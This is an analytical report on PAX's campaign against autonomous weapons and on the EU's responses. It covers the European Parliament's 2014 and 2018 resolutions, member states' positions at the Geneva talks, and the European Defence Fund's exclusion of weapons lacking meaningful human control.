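# PAX and the European Union's Measures on Autonomous Weapons

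## What is PAX, and how has it pressed the EU on autonomous weapons?

PAX, based in Utrecht, is the largest peace organisation in the Netherlands. Since 2013 it has campaigned for an international ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control, which campaigners call killer robots. Only governments can agree such a ban, and they have discussed the subject at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. PAX has also pressed the European Union. It welcomed a September 2018 resolution in which the European Parliament called for negotiations on a ban. It also welcomed a rule that bars the European Defence Fund, the EU's programme for joint military research and development, from paying for certain autonomous weapons.

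### The organisation and its campaign

PAX grew out of two older Dutch groups, IKV and Pax Christi, which both still appear in its statutes (PAX, 2024). Most of its work does not concern autonomous weapons. In 2024 it supported a local peace agreement in South Sudan and fought a court case over Dutch exports of F-35 parts to Israel. An undated profile on the Anna Lindh Foundation's website lists 105 paid staff and an annual budget of around €15 million. It also lists the Dutch foreign ministry and the EU among the funders, so PAX has taken money from authorities it also lobbies. Its present budget is probably much smaller. According to PAX's *Annual report 2024* (2026), the end of some subsidies would leave it with less than half its previous resources from January 2026.

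Daan Kayser is the most visible person in PAX's work on autonomous weapons. He represents PAX in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition of non-governmental organisations that has sought a treaty since 2013, and co-wrote PAX's three reports on European governments' positions. The acknowledgements of the 2017 and 2018 reports also thank Frank Slijper and Miriam Struyk for their input, without describing their roles. PAX co-founded the coalition, which by early 2014 had members in at least ten EU countries, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *European Parliament resolution a first*.

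### Which weapons PAX means

The two steps in an attack that matter most in this debate are selecting a target and attacking it, which diplomats call the critical functions. A lethal autonomous weapon, as campaigners use the term, performs both without meaningful human control. Meaningful human control requires that a person have enough say over the two steps, but the phrase has no single agreed definition. *Keeping Control* (Kayser and Denk, 2017) poses three questions about it for governments: which functions people need to control; at what stage they must exercise that control (before deployment, during it, or for each individual attack); and what would make the control real rather than nominal.

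A remotely piloted drone falls outside the category if its operator picks out a vehicle on a screen and fires, however much software helps fly the aircraft. The Dutch government does include the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into it. The people who launch it know what type of target it will look for, but not which radar it will hit.

Even this example is contested. Dutch officials accept that such a weapon is autonomous, but say people still control it in a wider sense because they program the target type and decide to launch. Other governments define autonomy much more narrowly. France reserved the term for systems with no human supervision. Britain reserved it for machines able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and concluded that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist and might never exist. A ban based on either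 definition would not cover any weapon now in service.

PAX wants a rule that present-day technology could violate. In *Crunch Time*, Kayser and Beck (2018) objected to exempting weapons merely because they already exist, and argued for one norm for both old and new systems. But they thought the existing systems that governments wanted to exempt had enough limits on time, place and type of target to remain under meaningful human control. PAX is therefore not asking governments to scrap every weapon with some automation in its critical functions.

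### Who decides in the EU

The European Parliament can adopt a resolution by itself, but a resolution is a statement of opinion and isn't binding. For a law on the Defence Fund, the European Commission must make a proposal, and the Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states vote, must both agree to it. Each government still decides which weapons its forces buy and what position it takes at the Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, excludes military use (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025).

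The Geneva talks run by consensus, so a few unwilling governments can hold up a treaty for years. The EU has had trouble presenting a common position there. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), said the EU lacked a clear stance because its members had no common view.

Campaigners can therefore influence how the EU spends its money by lobbying in Brussels, but they have to win votes for a treaty in national capitals. A European Parliament resolution helps mainly as an argument to put to ministers, who are free to ignore it. Ministers can also disregard a resolution from their own national parliament. Belgium's parliament adopted one asking the government to support a prohibition and to keep killer robots out of the Belgian army. In Geneva in 2018, however, Belgian diplomats called a French-German plan for a non-binding political declaration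 the most realistic way forward. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018) complained that the Belgian government had so far ignored its own parliamentarians.

### The 2014 resolution on armed drones

The Parliament first called for a ban less than a year after the Campaign's launch. On 27 February 2014 its members voted 534 to 49 for a resolution on the use of armed drones. In one clause they asked the member states, the Council and the EU's foreign policy chief to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that can carry out strikes "without human intervention". Greens/EFA, the group of Green and regionalist members, sponsored the resolution with support from other parties.

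The large majority is only limited evidence of members' views on autonomous weapons, because the resolution dealt mainly with drone strikes outside the international legal framework and the 534 members were voting on the whole text. The clause also set a loose test. A person launches a Harpy, so a government could argue that the Harpy's strikes involve human intervention. In 2018 members used tighter wording, asking for meaningful human control over the critical functions.

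The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots believed that this was the Parliament's first call for such a ban. It acknowledged that the resolution was non-binding but thought it likely to influence policy in EU countries. PAX published almost the same text on its own website. That week it also released a short animated film and a report with eight objections to fully autonomous weapons. Although PAX was campaigning at the time of the vote, neither organisation claimed to have proposed or drafted the clause. They quoted two members of the Parliament, both Greens. Tarja Cronberg of Finland wanted research on such weapons to stop, and Judith Sargentini of the Netherlands worried that nobody would be accountable for them.

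Members could also draw on advice that the Parliament itself had commissioned. In May 2013, nine months before the vote, it published a study that its human rights subcommittee had requested from the lawyer Nils Melzer. According to Kayser and Denk, Melzer recommended restricting certain unmanned weapons through either a binding international agreement or a non-binding code of conduct.

### The reports on governments' positions

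The best-documented part of PAX's European work is its series of reports on where governments stand. Kayser and Stepan Denk published the first, *Keeping Control*, in October 2017. They reviewed statements in Geneva and other forums, working papers and national policies up to August of that year, and sent written questions to foreign ministries. *Keeping Control* covers the EU's members, the four countries of the European Free Trade Association and the Holy See. Kayser and Denk cited SIPRI's advice that the EU help its members get a clear picture of the debate, a job that PAX in effect took on itself.

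Some entries give little detail. The one for Cyprus is a single sentence stating that the country had not made its position clear. Other entries show disagreement between countries. In 2015, Croatia said that an international prohibition should not be "something unthinkable", while the Czech Republic warned against jumping to the conclusion that a pre-emptive ban was needed.

PAX launched *Keeping Control* together with a second report, *Where to Draw the Line*, on trends in the technology. The systems described in the second report included missiles that can stay in the air for a long time before selecting and attacking a target.

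*Crunch Time*, by Kayser and Alice Beck, followed in November 2018, and PAX presented it at the UN in Geneva. Its basis is narrower: the statements that governments made at two week-long meetings there in April and August. Three of the entries give an idea of the range:

- Austria wanted a treaty to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that are not under meaningful human control. With Brazil and Chile, it proposed a mandate to start negotiating one.
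- France held that the weapons in question did not yet exist. It considered a binding treaty neither realistic nor desirable, and with Germany it proposed the political declaration.
- The Netherlands used a definition broad enough to cover weapons that nobody can call back after launch. It saw military advantages in such weapons, placed human control in the whole targeting process, and supported further discussion of a declaration.

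The totals in *Crunch Time* were discouraging for PAX. Of the 19 European states that spoke at the meetings, 11 supported a political declaration. Only Austria, the Holy See and Liechtenstein considered a legal instrument the only adequate answer, and of these only Austria is in the EU. Ten of the EU's 28 members at the time, including Croatia, made no statement at either meeting. Two months earlier, 82% of the votes in the European Parliament had gone to a resolution in favour of a treaty. This gap between the Parliament and the member states is the strongest reason for campaigners to lobby national governments.

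*Convergence* (Kayser and Beck, 2019), the third report, dealt mainly with human control and the policy options under discussion. Its stated aim was to inform delegations and other interested people, and some delegations gave PAX their statements directly. This is evidence that PAX had working contact with diplomats, but not that it influenced them.

All three are closer to reference works than to campaign leaflets. *Keeping Control* recommends that states agree on working definitions and say openly where they draw the line on autonomy. Its recommendations do not call for a ban, ask anything of the European Parliament, or cover the Defence Fund. All three publications probably helped the campaign indirectly. Anyone who wanted to question a minister about autonomous weapons could look up what that minister's diplomats had said in Geneva and compare it with a neighbouring country's position.

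### Direct evidence of lobbying

There is little on record about PAX's meetings with EU politicians on this subject. In *European parliament for killer robot ban*, its announcement of the 2018 vote, PAX said that it worked towards an international ban with the other members of the Campaign, and that it organised public debates and parliamentary meetings with other European peace organisations. PAX did not name these organisations or say when or where the events took place.

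PAX's announcements of the 2014, 2018 and 2019 decisions likewise mention no joint EU work with Human Rights Watch, the British disarmament group Article 36 or the European Network Against Arms Trade. The reports and the film are PAX's own work, but it shares its demand for a treaty with the whole coalition. Greens/EFA's *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (2018) presented the 2018 resolution as that group's initiative.

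After the 2018 vote, Kayser of PAX told the press that the Parliament's resolution would add to the momentum in Geneva. When the EU agreed the rule on the Defence Fund in 2019, Kayser called on national governments to "follow suit" and ban funding that would help bring about killer robots.

Official disclosures add little to the record of PAX's lobbying on autonomous weapons. The EU keeps a public database of organisations that try to influence its institutions, and the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines* set out what they must enter there. MP of the Week, a website that copies the meetings declared by members of the European Parliament, marks PAX as registered and lists two recent meetings. Its page *Thijs REUTEN* (2026) lists one in April 2025 about the Middle East with Reuten, a Dutch Social Democrat who works on defence. *Tineke STRIK* (2026) lists one in September 2025 about refugee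 rights with Strik, a Dutch Green. Autonomous weapons were not the declared subject of either meeting. Both lists begin in July 2024, so they don't cover any meetings PAX had before the votes of 2014 and 2018.

In its annual report for 2024, PAX names the military use of AI as a risk to watch across all its programmes. But its account of that year's lobbying in Brussels covers EU peacebuilding policy and Syrian refugees in Lebanon, and does not mention autonomous weapons. PAX also reports that civil society organisations had much less access to policy discussions in Brussels than before, as the EU turned towards defence, migration control and trade.

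## What did the European Parliament's 2018 resolution ask for, and what followed?

In September 2018 the Parliament largely repeated demands it had made two months earlier. On 5 July, in a resolution on the coming session of the UN General Assembly, members had called for an international ban on weapons that lack human control over the use of force, and for the EU to adopt a common position urgently. *Parliamentary actions in Europe*, published by the Campaign under its current name, Stop Killer Robots, gives the vote as 390 to 103, with 110 abstentions. Autonomous weapons were only one of many items in that resolution, and Greens/EFA wanted a debate and a resolution on them alone. It got both on 11 and 12 September.

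### The Greens/EFA and EPP drafts

The political groups put forward seven drafts. Two of them, both dated 5 September, show how far apart the groups began.

In *Resolutie van het Europees Parlement over autonome wapensystemen* (Bütikofer, Valero and colleagues, 2018), Greens/EFA asked the EU's foreign policy chief and the governments to agree a common position before the November 2018 meeting in Geneva. The position should guarantee human control over a weapon's critical functions while it is in use. Greens/EFA also asked them to work for an international ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human intervention, and thought it crucial to stop the research, development and production of such weapons. The group recalled the Parliament's position of 13 March 2018 on an earlier defence industry programme and said it was willing to take a similar one on the future Defence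 Fund.

The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in the Parliament, also asked for a common position. Its *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (Gahler, Preda and colleagues, 2018) set no date for one and did not mention a ban or a treaty. The group wanted to start with preliminary working definitions of lethal autonomous weapons and meaningful human control, and it suggested one for each.

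Their definition of autonomy was very narrow. It covered only weapons designed to be able to modify their own built-in logic, disregard their original task and change their rules of engagement, all without human interaction. The Harpy does none of this, since it looks for radars because people programmed it to. Armies seem to have no reason to order a weapon designed to disregard its task, so a ban based on this definition would probably have covered nothing.

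The EPP's idea of meaningful control was also undemanding. The operator only had to be able to change the weapon's task or call off an attack, so a weapon that found and chose its own targets would meet the standard as long as somebody could stop it.

Gahler and colleagues also exempted weapons designed to defend a country's own forces and population against fast threats such as missiles, munitions and aircraft, although a person should still decide whether to fire on an aircraft with people in it. They warned that Europe could lose its technological edge if it imposed too many restrictions on itself and other powers did not accept similar ones. Greens/EFA wanted to send the resolution to the Secretary-General of the UN, whereas the EPP wanted to send it to the Secretary General of NATO.

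### The joint text

Six groups then agreed on a single text. They were the EPP, the Social Democrats (S&D), the liberals (ALDE), Greens/EFA, the left (GUE/NGL) and the Eurosceptic EFDD. The conservative ECR group did not join them. The European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), an official summary, and the passages quoted by Conn (2018), in *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*, give the main demands:

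- The foreign policy chief, the member states and the Council should adopt a common position before the November meeting. It should ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions, "including during deployment".
- They should work towards the start of international negotiations on a legally binding instrument that prohibits lethal autonomous weapons.
- The EU should speak with one voice on the subject, and seek advice from experts, academics and civil society.
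- The Parliament was willing to take the same line on the Defence Fund as it had on the earlier programme.

Most of this comes from the Greens/EFA draft, but the request for a ban changed in two ways. Members now specified a legally binding instrument, which a political declaration of the French-German kind would not satisfy. But they asked governments only to work towards starting negotiations, whereas Greens/EFA had asked them to work for the ban itself. Members may also have dropped the demand to stop research. The Parliament's press release, reproduced in the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *European Parliament calls for killer robot ban* (2018), mentions only development and production.

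The joint text covers weapons that can choose and attack individual targets when no person has meaningful control over those two steps. This definition is close to the campaigners' test and is not the one the EPP wanted. Whether a Harpy fails that test depends on how much control one thinks its launch crew has.

The EPP did get a sentence stating that EU forces currently operate no lethal autonomous weapons. That sentence also limits what the resolution can mean, because if no weapon in service in 2018 counts, then meaningful human control cannot require more than people already had over those weapons. This protects the missile defences the EPP was worried about, at least the ones that European forces already had. The sentence fits less well with another passage, in which members described the weapons they opposed as ranging from "missiles capable of selective targeting" to learning machines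 that decide whom, when and where to fight.

The official summary's paragraph on the Defence Fund wrongly dates the Parliament's earlier position to 13 March 2013, and Parltrack, a website that copies the Parliament's records, repeats the mistake. Both drafts give the correct date, 13 March 2018. In 2013 the Commission had not yet proposed the programme that the position concerned.

After the vote, Greens/EFA (2018) wrote that the joint text "stresses that no money" from the future Fund would go into killer robots. This rather overstates the result, because members had only stated their position on a law that the Council would also have to accept. Still, this was the only demand in the resolution that the Parliament had real power to pursue.

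### The vote

On 12 September members adopted the joint text by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. Kayser and Beck gave this as an 82% majority, a fair figure for PAX to use, since 566 is 82.5% of the 686 members who took part. Leaving out the abstentions would raise support to 92%, and counting all 751 seats in the Parliament at the time would lower it to 75%.

The 2014 resolution on armed drones received a larger share of support. Stop Killer Robots put the vote at 90% for and 8% against, which implies that the campaign counted abstentions in the same way. The two figures are hard to compare because the 2014 text was mainly about drone strikes.

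### The objections and the replies

Members debated the resolution the day before the vote. The European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2018) shows that few speakers opposed human control itself. They disagreed about whether a ban would work and what its drawbacks would be.

Anna Fotyga, a Polish member speaking for the ECR, made the sharpest case against it. Independent experts and NATO representatives had recently told the Parliament's defence subcommittee that no Western democracy had a fully autonomous lethal weapon. She argued that the threat came mainly from authoritarian regimes, which do not usually submit to international law, so a ban could become a tool of international manipulation. Bogdan Zdrojewski of the EPP, also from Poland, accepted human control and clear rules on responsibility, but said that regulation must not block work on autonomous weapons, because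 that would be bad for Europe's security.

Supporters answered parts of this. Reinhard Bütikofer, the German Green whose name came first on his group's draft, argued that states would probably not be the only users of such weapons once they existed. If so, Europe has a reason to stop anyone from building them, even if it could build better ones than its rivals. Arne Lietz, a German Social Democrat, cited the international ban on chemical weapons as a precedent. Fabio Massimo Castaldo of the EFDD worried about hacking, errors and the difficulty of finding anyone responsible for a crime.

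None of them explained how to make an unwilling government comply. Fotyga's objection is strongest against Europe giving up the weapons on its own, and the resolution asked mainly for a treaty that would bind others too. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and verifying compliance would be hard when the difference between a permitted and a prohibited weapon may be in the software. The comparison with chemical weapons does not settle this, because inspectors can look for stocks of a chemical.

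Some members also feared that legislation could limit scientific progress on AI for everyday use, according to Psaledakis, who covered the debate for Reuters. Neena Gill, a British Social Democrat, asked Federica Mogherini, the EU's foreign policy chief, how the EU could restrict the weapons without hampering civilian research, since both use the same technology. She also asked how Mogherini defined meaningful human control and what degree of it she had in mind.

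In her opening speech, Mogherini had argued that agreed limits on military use would leave scientists free to explore everything else, because they would know that nobody would use their discoveries to harm innocent people. She compared AI researchers who refuse to work for the military to the nuclear scientists who opposed nuclear weapons after the Second World War. She did not define control for Gill, replying that even the definition of the weapons was not fully clear yet and that sound technical work had to come before the political decisions.

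*Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* (2018), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), summarizes the EU's position in four points: international law applies to all weapons; humans must decide on the use of lethal force, control the weapons and remain accountable; the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is the right place to discuss regulation; and new rules should not hamper civilian research. The EEAS wrote that the resolution reflected this position. That is partly true, but the resolution also called for a ban, which is not among the four points.

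Mogherini acknowledged that difference. She told members that governments had not agreed on any regulatory measure, whether a binding instrument or a political declaration. She wanted them to settle the content first and hoped that agreement on the form would follow. If they argued over form first, they might end up with "an empty instrument" without the support of the states that mattered most. Bütikofer, by contrast, wanted the EU to adopt a position by November in favour of a binding ban. Mogherini promised to consider the Parliament's view fully and to raise the subject with defence ministers.

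### Who can take credit

Greens/EFA has the best-supported claim to credit for the resolution. It said before the vote that it had pressed other groups for months to agree to a debate and a resolution, and afterwards that the adopted text was based on its ideas. A group's praise for its own work is weak evidence, but the drafts largely support it. The November deadline, the ban and the paragraph on the Fund were all in the Greens/EFA draft, and the EPP asked for none of them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also named the group as the sponsor. However, the resolution received 566 votes, far more than Greens/EFA had, and getting the EPP's agreement required concessions in the wording.

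In their draft, Bütikofer and colleagues cited the Campaign, which then had 70 member organisations in 30 countries, and gave Human Rights Watch, Article 36 and Amnesty International as examples, but did not mention PAX. PAX may still have had contact with them, since they named only three of the 70 members. A mention would have shown only that they knew of PAX's work, because a resolution's opening references can include organisations that proposed none of its text.

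The same caution applies to the University of Pretoria's *European Parliament resolution to ban killer robots cites UP Law research* (2018), which calls the work of the university's law professor Christof Heyns one of the main sources for the resolution. As a UN special rapporteur, Heyns presented a report in 2013 that called for a moratorium on developing these weapons, and the university credits him with putting the subject on the UN's agenda. The Greens/EFA draft does cite that report, but in a long list that also includes statements by the Red Cross and an opinion of the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body. Heyns probably had much more influence on the debate as a whole than on this text.

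AI researchers have a similar claim. According to Conn, the adopted text refers to open letters from 2015 and 2017 and to a pledge by 240 organisations and 3,089 individuals never to develop lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge was not in the Greens/EFA draft, so somebody added it during the negotiations between the groups. Toby Walsh, a researcher who helped create the letters, was glad to see politicians listening to scientists and engineers.

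PAX did not claim any part in drafting the resolution. After the vote, Reuters quoted a PAX statement saying the resolution added "important momentum" towards preventing the weapons. On its website, PAX said the new text was more specific than the 2014 text about the need to draw a clear line.

### What governments did

EU governments' positions that autumn did not reflect this momentum. Eighty-eight states had taken part in the Geneva meeting in late August, two weeks before the vote. They agreed that humans must remain accountable for the use of force and that the talks should continue, but they did not agree on what to do. Mogherini called the meeting's guiding principles a first step after a number of failures, while Lietz, in the same debate, called the negotiations a failure.

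At the end of September the Campaign published a survey of how EU members differed. Austria wanted to negotiate a treaty. Germany saw the political declaration it had proposed with France as a step towards new law, whereas France saw it as the final outcome. Ireland thought it premature to negotiate. Italy wanted to look at the potential benefits of autonomy and considered existing rules sufficient. Denmark had a "tech ambassador" and 17 foreign ministry staff working on technology diplomacy, yet rarely contributed to the talks. The Netherlands, PAX's home country, opposed negotiating new law and thought good programming before deployment was enough human control.

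A common position on autonomous weapons would have needed the agreement of all 28 governments, because the EU decides most foreign policy by unanimity. Austria and France would have had to agree on wording about a treaty within ten weeks. The EU could speak jointly in Geneva on less divisive points, and had already done so before the resolution. The EEAS's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2018) records a statement there in August on behalf of the EU and all its members. The Parliament did not get the more ambitious position it wanted. It again called for a common position and for negotiations on a ban in a January 2021 resolution on civil and military uses of AI and a February 2022 resolution on defence policy.

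Resistance was stronger outside the EU. Kayser and Beck counted Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States among the states that thought it was too early for any concrete measure in 2018.

Because the Geneva talks need consensus, supporters of new rules also turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. On 6 November 2025 its disarmament committee adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons for the third year running. The vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The resolution asked the Geneva group to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. An "instrument" can be a treaty or something weaker, and a vote in favour did not commit a government to a ban. By then the group had a working draft, which its chair revised as the talks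 went on. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes this "rolling text" as a significant milestone.

The group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. Governments had adopted that mandate by consensus, and every EU member belongs to the Convention, so none of them blocked it. Accepting the mandate is weaker than supporting a treaty, because a government that wants only a political declaration could accept the same terms. The Parliament had asked in 2018 for negotiations on a legally binding prohibition, but seven years later the General Assembly's committee still treated negotiations as a future step.

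## How did the European Defence Fund come to exclude some autonomous weapons?

The Parliament could only ask governments for a treaty, but it had a vote on the law that set up the European Defence Fund. The Commission had proposed such a fund in November 2016 to pay for joint military research and for equipment that several EU countries develop together. The EU first tried the idea on a smaller scale with the European Defence Industrial Development Programme, which had €500 million for 2019 and 2020. This programme led to the first disagreement between the Parliament and the Council about EU money for autonomous weapons.

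### The exclusion that governments removed

The Commission's June 2017 proposal for the programme contained nothing on autonomous weapons. That November Bodil Valero, a Swedish Green, tabled 61 amendments in the Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee (Parltrack, *Activities of Bodil VALERO related to 2017/0125(COD)*). One excluded fully autonomous weapons that allow lethal action "without meaningful human intervention", and any components, software or AI features that contributed to them, even indirectly. Another excluded armed drones until the Council had adopted rules on their use. She also wanted the EU budget to cover only the programme's administrative costs, and not to subsidise weapons development.

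The Industry Committee, which led the Parliament's work on the law, backed a narrower ban. It adopted a report by Françoise Grossetête, a French member of the EPP, according to the European Parliament's *European defence industrial development programme* (2018). The European Parliament's text of that report adds a paragraph 4a to Article 6, which covers the projects eligible for money. The paragraph barred funding for weapons of mass destruction, cluster munitions, anti-personnel landmines, incendiary weapons and fully autonomous weapons that can strike "without human control over the targeting and engagement decisions". It left out the ban on armed drones and the mention of software and components.

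This became the Parliament's negotiating mandate on 13 March 2018, and members recalled the position in their September resolution. But the Parliament still had to negotiate with governments, which did not accept this part of the mandate.

In May 2018 the Council of the European Union drew up a table comparing the Parliament's text with the governments'. In place of the Parliament's list, the governments' version had one sentence barring products that international law already prohibits. No treaty prohibited autonomous weapons as such, so that sentence did not exclude them. The governments mentioned them only in a recital, one of the numbered statements of reasons at the start of an EU law. Recitals can guide the interpretation of a law but do not impose rules. This one covered weapons designed for lethal strikes "without any human control over the engagement decisions" and made their eligibility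 depend on developments in international law, so a future treaty could make them ineligible.

The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1092 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), kept the governments' sentence and recital but dropped the Parliament's exclusion. According to another recital, member states use unmanned aircraft, vehicles and vessels to strike military targets, and the EU planned to keep supporting their development, which was close to the opposite of what Valero had wanted for drones.

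Members of the European Parliament approved the law on 3 July 2018. Two days later they called for an international ban on weapons without human control. In *EP allows EU militarisation and the development of controversial weapons*, the European Network Against Arms Trade accused the Parliament of permitting controversial weapons. The text of the law supports the accusation with regard to autonomous weapons.

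### From the Commission's proposal to the 2019 deal

The Commission proposed the Defence Fund on 13 June 2018, three weeks before that vote. Its proposal again mentioned autonomous weapons only in a recital, as Anna Turek (2024) explains in *The European Defence Fund*, a paper for Article 36. Turek is a data protection lawyer at the Parliament but wrote in a personal capacity. The recital is almost word for word the one that governments had put into the smaller programme a month earlier. The Commission thus started from the governments' position, not the Parliament's.

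The September resolution did not change that position. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) sets out the text that the governments' ambassadors agreed on 14 November. That text kept the recital, and its article on eligible projects barred only weapons prohibited by international law.

The Parliament wanted a rule in the article itself. The first version of its amendment quoted by Turek denied money to any lethal autonomous weapon that could select and attack individual targets without meaningful human control. Members were trying to write this test, which came from the September resolution, into law.

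On 12 December 2018 the Parliament adopted its position on the Fund by 337 votes to 178, with 109 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Defence Fund, European Parliament ready for negotiations with Council*. That is 54% of those voting, against 82% for the resolution three months earlier. Members were voting on the whole Fund, and someone who disliked military subsidies could oppose it while favouring the ban, so the lower figure does not show that support for the exclusion had fallen. Zdzisław Krasnodębski, a Polish member of the ECR, the group that had stayed out of the joint resolution, was in charge of the file. The Greens and the Social Democrats tried to give the Commission the power to reject a project on ethical grounds after it had passed.

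Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council first met on 16 January 2019 and reached a provisional deal at their third meeting, early on 20 February. A source told Agence Europe that much of the discussion about which projects to exclude had been about lethal autonomous weapons (*Partial European Parliament Council political agreement on future European Defence Fund*). Governments moved from a non-binding recital to a binding exclusion, but the exclusion that became law is narrower than the one the Parliament first drafted.

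The Parliament approved the outcome on 18 April 2019. The two sides had put off deciding the fund's budget until governments agreed the EU's budget for 2021 to 2027, and they did not adopt the law until 29 April 2021. The United Kingdom had left the EU by then, and all 27 remaining governments voted in favour.

By then the Fund had shrunk. The Commission had proposed €13 billion, with €4.1 billion for research and €8.9 billion for development. Critics and supporters used the €13 billion figure in 2019, although the Council's text still had it in square brackets, which usually mark unsettled points. The current version of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) gives the Fund €9.453 billion. This includes €1.5 billion that a 2024 amendment reserved for a wider EU scheme to support strategic technologies. Without that money, the Fund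 has about €7.95 billion, or 61% of the original proposal.

### How the wording changed

The funding exclusion is the second paragraph of Article 10(6). The first paragraph repeats the older rule against weapons that international law prohibits. The table compares the exclusion with the two texts that came before it.

| | Commission's proposal (2018) | Parliament's first amendment | Final law (2021) |
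|---|---|---|---|
| What is missing | "any human control" | "meaningful human control" | "the possibility for meaningful human control" |
| Control over what | Engagement decisions | Selecting and attacking | Selection and engagement decisions |
| Type of strike | Lethal strikes | Attacks on individual targets | "strikes against humans" |
| Exceptions | None | None | Early warning systems; countermeasures for defensive purposes |
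| Effect | Eligible unless international law changes | No EU money | No EU money |

The Parliament won on two points. The weapons are excluded from funding whatever the outcome of the talks in Geneva, and human control has to be meaningful, so a token role is not enough. The other changes all narrow the exclusion.

The Parliament's wording would have denied funding to any weapon that attacks without meaningful control, while the final wording, which refers to "the possibility for" control, excludes a weapon only if its design makes such control impossible. A practical argument for the final wording is that the Commission decides on funding years before any soldier uses the weapon, when it can check whether the design includes controls but not whether anybody will use them. However, a manufacturer may be able to satisfy the rule with a feature that armies then ignore.

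The phrase "strikes against humans" probably narrows the exclusion more than any other change, because autonomous weapons might instead target radars, missiles, empty vehicles or unmanned boats. The law leaves open whether a strike on an occupied target, such as a tank, counts as a strike against humans, even though it will usually kill the tank's crew. Turek takes the clause to be mainly about weapons that target people, and points out that the International Committee of the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots both want to prohibit these weapons.

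The exception for early warning and defensive countermeasures matters mainly where a defensive weapon might hit people, for example by firing at a crewed aircraft, since an early warning system does not attack anything and a countermeasure against a missile does not strike a human. Unlike the exemption in the EPP's draft resolution, the final one does not require a person to decide in such a case. It also does not define "defensive purposes", a term that governments apply to many weapons.

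The clause is also limited to projects "for the development of" the weapons. Negotiators left out parts and software, which Valero's 2017 amendment had mentioned. A project to improve software that recognises people in video could help somebody build an excluded weapon later, but it would not obviously be a project for developing one.

### Four weapons tested against the clause

The answers below are readings of the text, not rulings by a court or the Commission.

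- A drone that searches for people and attacks them, with nobody able to intervene, is what the clause most clearly excludes. Even so, an applicant could argue that the launch crew has meaningful control because it sets the area and the time limit. The Dutch government makes a similar argument about the Harpy.
- A munition that hunts radars or empty vehicles by itself can receive EU money, since it does not strike humans. The Parliament's first amendment might have excluded it, depending on how much control one thinks its crew has. If people are operating the radar, the answer is less certain, but the munition selects the radar and not the people.
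- A ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles is eligible on two grounds: its targets are not human, and it is a defensive countermeasure. If the same gun can also fire automatically at crewed aircraft or small boats, only the second ground remains.
- A weapon that normally asks a person to approve each attack, but has a switch to turn approval off, is the hardest case. Read literally, the clause does not exclude it, because the possibility of control exists. One can answer that the law refers to control "when carrying out strikes", and that with approval off there is none at that moment. The literal reading seems more likely to prevail, since the exclusion concerns what a weapon makes possible.

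The last case matters most in practice. A company that wanted to build an autonomous weapon for use against people would have good military reasons to include an approval mode anyway, for testing and for missions with civilians nearby. If the literal reading is right, few companies would need to give up a project because of the exclusion, since they could comply by adding a control that their customers could switch off.

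### Does the clause create a legal test?

Turek is more hopeful. She calls the regulation the first binding act at international level to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. In her view, it turns meaningful human control from a campaigners' phrase into a legal test of whether a weapon is acceptable. Some EU governments had opposed the phrase in international talks but accepted it as workable in the regulation. She also argues that lawmakers would not have added a separate paragraph on autonomous weapons if they had thought existing international law was enough.

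The first part of this is hard to dispute, because the phrase "meaningful human control" is in a binding law that the Commission has to apply when it decides what to fund. A diplomat who says in Geneva that the phrase is too vague for a legal text now has to explain why their government voted for a law that contains it.

The vote is weaker evidence of what governments believe. The fund was worth billions of euros to their defence industries, so a government could accept one paragraph it disliked to get the rest. Governments that considered existing law sufficient could agree without changing their minds, and they could regard a condition on EU spending as a much smaller commitment than a treaty.

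The test is also incomplete because the European Union's regulation, which defines 24 terms, does not define "lethal autonomous weapon" or "meaningful human control". It defines "control" only as decisive influence over a company. Whoever applies the clause has to work out what makes human control meaningful, which governments had failed to agree on in Geneva. Turek therefore wants the officials who run the Fund to join the international discussions and explain how they apply the test.

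She acknowledges that the exclusion governs only the EU's budget. France or Poland may still develop the same weapon with national money, buy it abroad or use it, and the law expressly leaves arms exports to each government. She also notes that concern about weapons that target people is not limited to those that nobody could control, and says the wording should not be "an end point".

### The reactions

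PAX welcomed the February 2019 deal as "an important step to prevent companies from developing such weapons", but did not claim to have secured the exclusion. It saw the decision as one of the first steps towards guaranteeing human control over selecting and attacking military targets, and was glad that the EU had acted before treaty negotiations had begun. PAX also called the €13 billion "staggering", and Daan Kayser asked national governments to follow the EU and warned that the Fund might pay for other controversial weapons without parliamentary scrutiny.

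PAX's announcement says that the EU will not fund projects to develop lethal autonomous weapons, and leaves out the qualifications. This is too broad a description of the final law, which allows the Fund to support a weapon that selects and attacks vehicles by itself. Most campaigners would consider such a weapon a killer robot.

In Greens/EFA's *Deal on EU fund a worrying gift to defence industry*, issued on the day of the deal, Reinhard Bütikofer said the group had secured the exclusion during that night's negotiations. The claim is plausible, because he followed the file for the group and Valero had proposed an exclusion for the earlier programme more than a year before. But he also wrote of his group's "previous" success in legislating against such weapons, although the only earlier legislation, the 2018 programme, had ended without an exclusion.

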